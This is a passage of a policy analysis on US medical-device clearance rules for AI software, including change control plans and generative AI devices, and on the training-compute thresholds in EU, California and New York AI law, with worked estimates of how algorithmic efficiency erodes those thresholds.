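The FDA defends the process in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. Each year, fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices are subject to one of the two more serious types of recall. The agency has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, 1,477 of them since 2012. The average application now runs to more than 1,000 pages, over twice its length in 2009. A 2% yearly risk of recall would still add up to about 18% over ten years, but many recalls correct a label or a faulty batch and do not mean that the design was dangerous.

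Critics have also counted serious recalls by route. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most dangerous, and found that 80 of the devices had come through 510(k) and 21 through premarket approval. Since nearly all reviewed devices go through 510(k), those with premarket approval had serious recalls at a much higher rate. A higher rate is expected because they are the riskiest devices, so the count does not show which procedure catches faults better.

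The best argument for keeping 510(k) is practical. Emergo by UL counted 3,238 clearances and 41 original premarket approvals in 2025. If the FDA moved a tenth of the clearances to premarket approval, approvals would rise almost ninefold. Shapiro argues that comparison suits the wide variety of moderate-risk devices, and that without it the rules might have strangled the US device industry "in the crib". Most new thermometers and surgical tools do not need a fresh trial, and requiring one would delay them and take reviewers away from devices that do need a trial.

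Better predicates would answer part of the criticism with little added burden. In its 2023 draft advice, the FDA recommended choosing predicates that makers had tested by well-established methods and that had no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. It had earlier considered publishing a list of clearances that relied on old predicates, but commenters pointed out that some old implants have long records of safe use. The draft advice was only a recommendation, and the agency's own example included an exception. The only suitable predicate for a bone-measuring device had been through a design-related recall, but the maker could still use it if it disclosed the recall and explained how its tests dealt with the fault. For some familiar types of device, the FDA also lets makers meet published performance criteria instead of testing against a predicate.

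### How far the process locks in older designs

A maker with a good predicate pays less, waits less and usually runs no trial, while a maker whose product does the same job in an unfamiliar way pays nearly seven times the fee and faces a real chance of refusal. The process therefore favours established designs over new ones. It also favours later makers of a new type of device over the first, which pays the most.

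Risk accounts for part of this. Regulators know less about an unfamiliar device, and it was reasonable to ask more of IDx-DR than of the software that helps a doctor read the same photographs. But the law puts a new device in Class III because it is new, even if it is harmless, and De Novo only partly offsets this. Stern's finding that published guidelines shortened reviews suggests that some of the pioneer's delay has little to do with risk.

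The disadvantage for a new design usually does not last, because once the FDA grants a De Novo request, other makers can use that device as a predicate, as Eyenuk did. After NHTSA's exemption for Zoox, by contrast, the next company with an unusual vehicle still has to file its own petition. In this respect, De Novo is the better way to admit a new design, and 510(k) is a weaker case of lock-in than the federal brake standard. The loss is in devices that nobody develops because the first firm would have to pay for evidence that its rivals could use.

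Every maker of a high-risk device, however, has to prove safety and effectiveness separately, even for a type that doctors have used for decades. As experience accumulates, the FDA can move a type to a lower class, which would let new entrants use 510(k). Kessler and Phillips report that this happens less often than Congress expected, partly because legal limits keep the agency from using the data in earlier approval files. Companies that already have approval also resist reclassification, because the cost of premarket approval keeps competitors out. The resulting lock-in favours incumbents and, unlike a pioneer's delay, lasts until the FDA changes the classification.

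## Medical AI that changes after approval

A 510(k) review compares one version of a new device with its predicate. For a thermometer, one review before sale is usually enough, because the thermometers made five years later work the same way. AI software can change much more, because its developer can retrain it on new patient data while it is on sale. The retrained program may give a different answer for the same scan, so clinics may be using software that the FDA never reviewed.

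### A new application for each significant change

A device maker generally has to file a new application for each significant change it wants to make, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. Retraining a model to find more tumours probably counts as significant, but correcting a typo in a menu does not.

A company that retrained its model every three months and needed a 510(k) each time would pay about $115,000 a year at the standard fee. The delay would probably hurt more. If each review took 165 days, about the recent average in one FDA office, every version would be more than five months old when it reached clinics and more than eight months old when the next one replaced it.

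A competitor with a fixed model pays for approval and waits for it only once. The rule therefore favours firms that ship fixed models, even where an updated model would serve patients better. A firm that could retrain its model every three months may do so once a year, or not at all. Under California's robotaxi rules, Waymo similarly needs new approval each time it expands its territory.

### The safety reason for fixing the product

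*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could drift from the version the FDA reviewed. The drift can harm some patients even when the average result improves. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and clinics scan 900 of them on a common type of machine and 100 on an older type. The original model finds 90% of the cases in each group, or 900 in total. After retraining, it finds 93% on the common machine (837) and 75% on the older one (75). The total rises to 912, but the software now misses 25 of the 100 patients scanned on the older machine instead of 10.

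A bad update can also reach every clinic at once, whereas a factory fault often affects a single batch. That is a good reason to test each new version before release, but it is less clear that the FDA has to review every one.

The FDA has been most cautious about "unlocked" devices, whose models keep learning while clinics use them. It had authorised none by November 2024, according to its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisers. Makers instead retrain their models separately and release them as new versions.

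### Agreeing the changes in advance

The FDA proposed a new approach to updates in a discussion paper in 2019, when AI devices were still rare. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that fewer than 100 had been authorised by 2018.

In December 2022, Congress passed a short section, now in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, that lets a device maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without applying again. A 510(k) device must be safe and effective even if the maker never changes it, so a company cannot sell a weak model on the promise that it will improve. The device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. A program that screens for one eye disease could probably use a plan to become more accurate, but adding a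 second disease might well require a new application.

The FDA published draft advice on the plans in April 2023. It finalised the advice in December 2024 with few major changes, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), and reissued it in August 2025. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, lists what a plan must contain:

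- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing each change, with pass marks that the maker sets beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Fibresolve, from the Californian start-up Imvaria, shows how a change plan works. The software helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without a tissue sample. It had no predicate, so it went through De Novo review. The FDA authorised its change plan at the same time. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under that plan. The updated version had to reach the same pass marks as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The developers also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of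 patients.

The fixed pass marks prevent the gradual decline that a chain of predicates can hide, because overall accuracy must meet the same minimum after every update. The check on patient groups is weaker because it compares each version with the one before, so small losses for one group could still add up.

An early firm's updates under a plan do not make entry harder for later firms, because only the version that the FDA reviewed can serve as a predicate. If a program found 88% of cases at clearance and 94% after three updates, a newcomer would compare its own program with the 88% version. This rule also keeps versions that the FDA has never examined out of the chain of predicates.

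### Who has a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a change plan. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. American companies made 17, and companies from eight other countries made the rest. The FDA finalised its advice on these plans only that December, so the share with one has probably risen since. Some makers of the other 140 devices may not have wanted to retrain their models.

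These figures do not show whether large firms benefit more than small ones. To write a plan, a company has to predict how its model will change, set aside patient data for tests it has not yet run, and employ people who know what the FDA will accept. A large firm with hundreds of client hospitals can do this more easily. But each application that a plan replaces saves a small firm a larger share of its staff time and budget, and Imvaria, a start-up, has had a plan accepted. On balance, plans probably favour firms with a steady supply of new patient data, which tend to be large.

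A maker submits its plan as part of an application, so a company that already sells a 510(k) device without a plan would have to file again to add one.

### Products with no single use

A change plan depends on the maker being able to say what the device is for. IDx-DR does one test for one disease, while generative AI, which produces new text or images, can respond to almost any request. Many generative products run on a foundation model, a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

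The FDA holds that foundation models are generally not medical devices, because their developers do not intend them for a medical purpose. A company that builds a diagnostic product on such a model may be selling a device, and it is responsible for the whole product. The agency judges intended use by how the company describes, designs and sells the product.

The boundary is hard to maintain in practice. In the FDA's example, a company sells software that summarises a conversation between a doctor and a patient. If the software invents a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned, it does something the company did not intend and the agency did not review. Testing is also a problem, because trials the size of IDx's for 500 diseases would need 450,000 people, or somewhat fewer if each person helped to test for several diseases.

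By early September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive. None of those devices, then, writes its answers with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In late November *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced a breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports. The designation can speed up a review, as it did for IDx, but does not permit sale.

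Companies can use foundation models if they narrow the product. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports a 510(k) clearance for software derived from a foundation model. The software checks chest X-rays for specified problems, such as lung nodules and collapsed lungs, so reviewers could compare it with earlier programs that do the same.

Other companies avoid review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many are building administrative tools until the FDA clarifies its requirements, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". An FDA pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from patients without first obtaining authorisation. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

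General chatbots face the lightest rules. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory meeting about research in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models had used one for mental health. The FDA does not currently regulate those chatbots as devices, but a company would generally need the agency's permission to offer the same model as a treatment for depression. As with Level 2 driving systems in California, a company's duties depend heavily on how it describes its product.

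### The FDA's 2026 questions

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to the agency's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The page leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legislation.

Under the approach the FDA is considering, a product's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but suggests refinements. The Chamber's members include both device makers and suppliers of foundation models.

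The FDA suggests testing products with many uses much as doctors qualify. The product would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example by running the software in a working clinic without letting it affect anyone's care. This would be closer to a performance standard than a predicate comparison is, and it could suit several kinds of model.

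Regulating changes after approval is the harder part. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from letting makers record updates in their own quality systems to requiring the FDA's permission before each one, with change plans as one option in between. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that current quality rules require new tests when a maker changes its design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

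The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would help developers who improve their products while they are in use. Lenz doubts the change will come easily, because the agency has offered a similar trade for other devices and has been reluctant to follow through.

Many device makers do not control the model inside their product. A company that trains its own model can describe next year's changes in a plan, but one that rents access to somebody else's model may not know what those changes will be. Under the FDA's older guidance on off-the-shelf software, the device maker "gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility". A small firm could download an open-weight model, which anybody can copy and run, and keep its copy fixed, but the model would then change only if the firm retrained it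 itself.

The FDA has suggested a master file as a remedy. The supplier of a foundation model could give the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to the file in their applications. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement for suppliers of ingredients such as gel capsules. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

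Master files would help small device makers most, since large ones are more likely to train their own models or be able to demand information from a supplier. But filing would be voluntary, and if only one or two suppliers filed, device makers would have a strong reason to build on those suppliers' models, even if other models were safer. The FDA could reduce this risk by also accepting equivalent evidence from device makers that test an outside model themselves.

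More than 500 comments reached the agency, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they disagree about the best approach.

### Where the bias remains

Updated models still face a heavier regulatory burden than fixed ones, but the gap is much smaller than it was before 2022. Makers that can foresee their changes can now avoid most repeat applications. The remaining burden falls mainly on firms that cannot foresee them, either because they are new to the field or because another company controls the model.

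The risk to patients justifies much of this regulation. Somebody has to check that a retrained model has not become worse for some patients, and a change plan keeps that check while removing the wait. A device maker can hardly vouch for its product if it does not know what its supplier has changed. It is harder to defend treating medical products and general chatbots differently, because the same model can give the same bad advice under either label. People may trust a product more when a company sells it as treatment, which is a reason to ask more of that company but a poor reason to ask nothing of companies that sell general chatbots.

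The old rule on updates did not last long enough to count as lock-in. Less than four years passed between the FDA's 2019 proposal and the statute, and few AI devices were on sale during that time. The federal brake-pedal requirement has lasted much longer.

The lasting effects for generative devices will depend on which product the FDA authorizes first. That product would probably need a De Novo request, and the FDA would write special controls with it in mind. Several companies with breakthrough designations make software that drafts radiology reports. If one of them comes first, controls that specify how to test a draft report would suit other radiology companies but be of little use to a firm whose product talks to patients.

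## How training-compute thresholds decide which AI developers are covered

The FDA regulates a medical AI product according to its maker's intended use, and generally does not regulate the underlying foundation model. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful general models, regardless of how they are used. To identify these models, each law uses training compute as a proxy and sets a compute threshold above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

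### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data. Researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting its data fall in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern called scaling laws. Models that predict better also tend to be better at useful tasks, and at dangerous ones such as hacking.

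Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Companies that rent out chips can check the amount of compute without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude measure of danger. Improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They would therefore use the threshold only to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models. The test results would determine the safeguards.

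### Counting a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

*training compute* = *chips* × *peak operations per second* × *utilisation* × *seconds*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days at 35% utilisation. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is

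50,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

That total exceeds both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. With 10,000 chips, the total would be about 3.6 × 10^25, which exceeds only the EU threshold. The smaller cluster would pass 10^25 after about 17 days and 10^26 after 165 days.

For many language models, the second method estimates training compute as roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In the Commission's example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

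The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 operations could therefore report 9 × 10^24 and still have made an acceptable estimate. The California and New York laws don't prescribe a method.

### Two American thresholds that are gone

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the first to use a compute threshold. It required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the models from theft. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

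California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) reports that the final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, questioning whether regulation should be based on cost and compute rather than a system's actual risks.

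### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission uses training compute to help decide which models fall into each. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip much of the documentation.

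The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the open-source exemptions no longer apply to it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which may be before training starts. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

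The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

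Many firms modify a model that another company trained. The Commission treats such a firm as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 1.8 × 10^26 model above, the limit would be 6 × 10^25. If the firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is one-eighteenth as much. Developers have to give the figure to regulators but not to the firms that build on their models, so a small company's duties can depend on whether its supplier shares the figure.

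### California and New York

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text.

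Large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state their assessments of models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. The version Governor Hochul first signed, in December 2025, was broader. It counted a developer as large if the developer had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the compute cost more than $5 million (Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Amendments in March 2026 removed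 both provisions. A laboratory that had spent $200 million on compute for frontier models but had no customers would have counted as large under the first version but would not under the amended one.

Under the amended rules in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), frontier developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of the office that administers the law. Only large developers face the penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

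### Which operations count

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets a score. All three laws count this later work, but they differ in how much else they specify.

| Compute spent on | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
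| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data with a model | Counts, unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' questions (inference) | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The EU rule on generated data covers the compute used to generate examples, even those the developer rejects. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100.

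Whether a threshold counts compute used after pre-training can decide which developers it covers. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier developer in California. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, so the developer would not be covered. They argued in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew. That was a fair reason to ignore fine-tuning then, but it is a poor one for a developer that uses nearly half its compute for reinforcement learning.

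The EU and California also treat modified models differently. In California, a firm becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. A firm that used 7 × 10^25 operations to modify the 1.8 × 10^26 model would have provider duties in the EU but none under the California law.

If all fine-tuning counts toward the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer whose model was trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross it by adding safety training that used just over 1% of the original compute. This gives the developer an incentive to skip that training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests exempting work that only reduces risks to society, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. That would remove the incentive, though much of what developers call safety work also makes a model more useful.

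### Who is on each side

Most developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders rely on estimates. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 4 and a large model from the French company Mistral as examples above 10^25. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names Google, Meta and Anthropic among the companies affected by the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

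The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is growing. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months. The lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers far more models. By July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

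In California the group is smaller and harder to list. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic pass the revenue test, but each is a large frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. One such run is enough, even if the company's later models use less. Mistral is above the EU threshold but would need a much larger run to be covered in California. New York will publish a list of the large developers that file statements, which should settle some of these questions in 2027.

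Start-ups that run or lightly adapt someone else's model fall below every threshold for frontier or systemic-risk models. Nearly all universities do too, and New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges.

### What compliance costs

None of the laws includes a figure for the cost of compliance, but a rough calculation shows that it would weigh most on firms with smaller training runs. Suppose a developer needs ten specialists to run the tests and write the reports, at $300,000 each, or $3 million a year in total, and rents chips like those in the earlier example for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 4 million chip-hours and cost about $8 million. A run of 10^26 would cost about $80 million.

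The specialists would then add more than a third to the cost of a final training run at the EU threshold, but only about 4% at the American threshold. Both shares would be lower relative to a developer's whole budget, which also covers researchers and experiments. Still, a company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP no longer necessarily has hundreds of millions to spend.

The extra cost is probably lowest for the leading companies. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety plans before SB 53 required them, and the law lets a developer include its report in documents it already publishes. A newcomer would have to build the same procedures from scratch.

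Fines can also take a larger share of turnover from smaller firms. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could in principle lose 15% of it.

### What AI companies asked for

Two of the largest companies supported thresholds before any government had adopted one. In May 2023, OpenAI proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute as a starting point for governing superintelligence (AI far more able than people). Microsoft suggested the same month that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", as Pistillo and colleagues record.

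Since then, much of the lobbying has concerned how to count training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommended in 2024 that companies count only the end-to-end training of the final model and leave out discarded branches of development. Casper and colleagues objected that developers could then move much of their work into activities that don't count.

An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, shows what some in the industry wanted from the Commission in 2025. It accepted compute as a temporary measure but asked the Commission to:

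- raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP
- stop counting the compute used to generate training data
- stop adding a modifier's compute to that of the original model to see whether the total passed 10^25
- let developers use tests of capability as an alternative.

The industry got one of these, since the final guidelines use the one-third rule for modifiers instead of such a sum. They still count privately generated data, and the threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). But the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

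These requests don't look like an attempt to keep rivals out. A company above 10^26 would gain little from a higher threshold, while a challenger between the two thresholds would escape the heavier duties. The request on generated data is more self-interested, since it would most help developers that own strong models and can use them to produce data. In California, the sponsors of SB 53 were the campaign groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

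### Do thresholds protect small firms or entrench large ones?

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after the SB 1047 veto, argues that dropping thresholds would hurt start-ups. Without a threshold to determine which models are tested for dangerous abilities, every developer might have to run expensive tests that only the largest could afford. If 200 developers each had to spend $3 million a year, the total would be $600 million, most of it spent on models that could not cause the harm in question.

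A compute threshold can hardly entrench large developers against a firm below it, because they have to pay compliance costs and the smaller firm doesn't. Comparing thresholds only with universal testing is a little unfair, though, because a government could also use a cheap first test or exempt small firms directly.

The entrenchment claim is stronger for a firm that is trying to catch up. To compete, it has to cross the compute threshold and take on compliance costs that the leaders spread over far more revenue. California and New York largely avoid this problem with their revenue test, because a challenger with revenue below $500 million has only the lighter duties. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue test. The Commission has promised particular consideration to companies that had not released a model of this kind before August 2025, which helps newcomers but depends on officials'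 discretion.

The EU's problem grows over time because, as Heim and Koessler point out, cheaper computing brings firms with fewer resources over a fixed threshold. If the price of an operation fell by a third each year, the $8 million run would cost about $2.4 million after three years, while the cost of ten specialists would stay much the same. The threshold would then protect fewer small firms each year. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

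A small company can build a dangerous model, so risk may still justify duties for some small firms. But if two companies build equally capable models, one with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 2 × 10^25, the AI Act presumes systemic risk only in the second. The first model is subject to the systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates it individually. Developers near the threshold therefore have a reason besides cost to seek the same capability with less training compute.

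## Capable models trained below the threshold

The assumption that building one of the best models takes a very large training run is less reasonable now than it was in October 2023, when President Biden's order set the first compute threshold. Developers now use more efficient algorithms, add reinforcement learning after pre-training, train models on the outputs of stronger ones, and let a model work for longer on each question. They do this mainly to save money or improve their products, but these methods can also keep a capable model under a legal threshold.

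### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains.

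The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So Anthropic did not get under 10^26 by leaving out work that California counts. The company did not say which models it meant. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that several versions of Claude Opus were below 10^26 and that the Mythos and Fable models were above it. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, which would be at least three times too high. Outsiders often estimate training compute from the number of chips, but a chip can do two to four times as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so they can easily be wrong by that much if they don't know which format a developer used.

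The disclosure matters most in California, where a developer must publish a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the National Law Review explains. The duty to report safety incidents applies above the same threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a rival with an equally capable model below the threshold could lawfully publish nothing.

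Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had already fallen outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers many of the Claude models that California's misses.

### Better algorithms

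The laws count training operations regardless of how capable the resulting model is. Developers commonly get more capability from each operation by splitting a model into parts and running only some of them for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. If every parameter had been active, it would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

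Other Chinese developers of open-weight models have made the same choice. The table applies the rule to figures that the developers published.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
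| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

Reinforcement learning would add to these totals, and later Chinese models may have used more compute. But even if the full totals were double the figures in the table, all three models would stay under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The table's figures are at most a twentieth of California's threshold.

### How fast a threshold erodes

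Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithms improve. Tests soon become too easy for new models, so the researchers first had to put old and new models on one scale. They gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and assumed that

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% and α depends on the benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

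Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains how to separate gains from compute and gains from software. If ten times more training compute adds 10 points to a model's capability, and models trained with the same compute gain 7.8 points a year, then a year of better software has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.78, or about six. Ho and colleagues did find a sixfold gain per year.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26/6^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The compute needed falls to 10^25 FLOP when 6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10/ln 6, or about 1.3 years. The sixfold rate is at the high end of estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of about threefold a year, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a range of two to six.

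| Efficiency gain per year | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

Just over three years have passed since Biden's order. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 now needs compute only slightly above the EU threshold.

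The true rate could be higher. These studies use public estimates of training compute. If those estimates are too high for recent models in particular, as Kaplan's statement suggests for Claude, the studies attribute to compute some gains that came from software. AI may also speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping. If algorithms also improved twice as fast, efficiency would rise sixfold every six months, and the compute needed would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in about eight months.

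How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to identify the leading developers could keep working as the compute needed for a given capability falls, because the leaders can use better algorithms too. A developer that still uses 10^26 FLOP gets a far better model than it would have three years ago. However, Anthropic is one of the leaders, and it advanced the frontier with models below 10^26 FLOP.

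### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning counts towards all three thresholds, but an operation used for it can improve a particular skill much more than one used for pre-training. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this was roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing does not prove the cause, but it suggests that a total of 10^26 operations no longer indicates the same capability as it did when nearly all of them went into pre-training.

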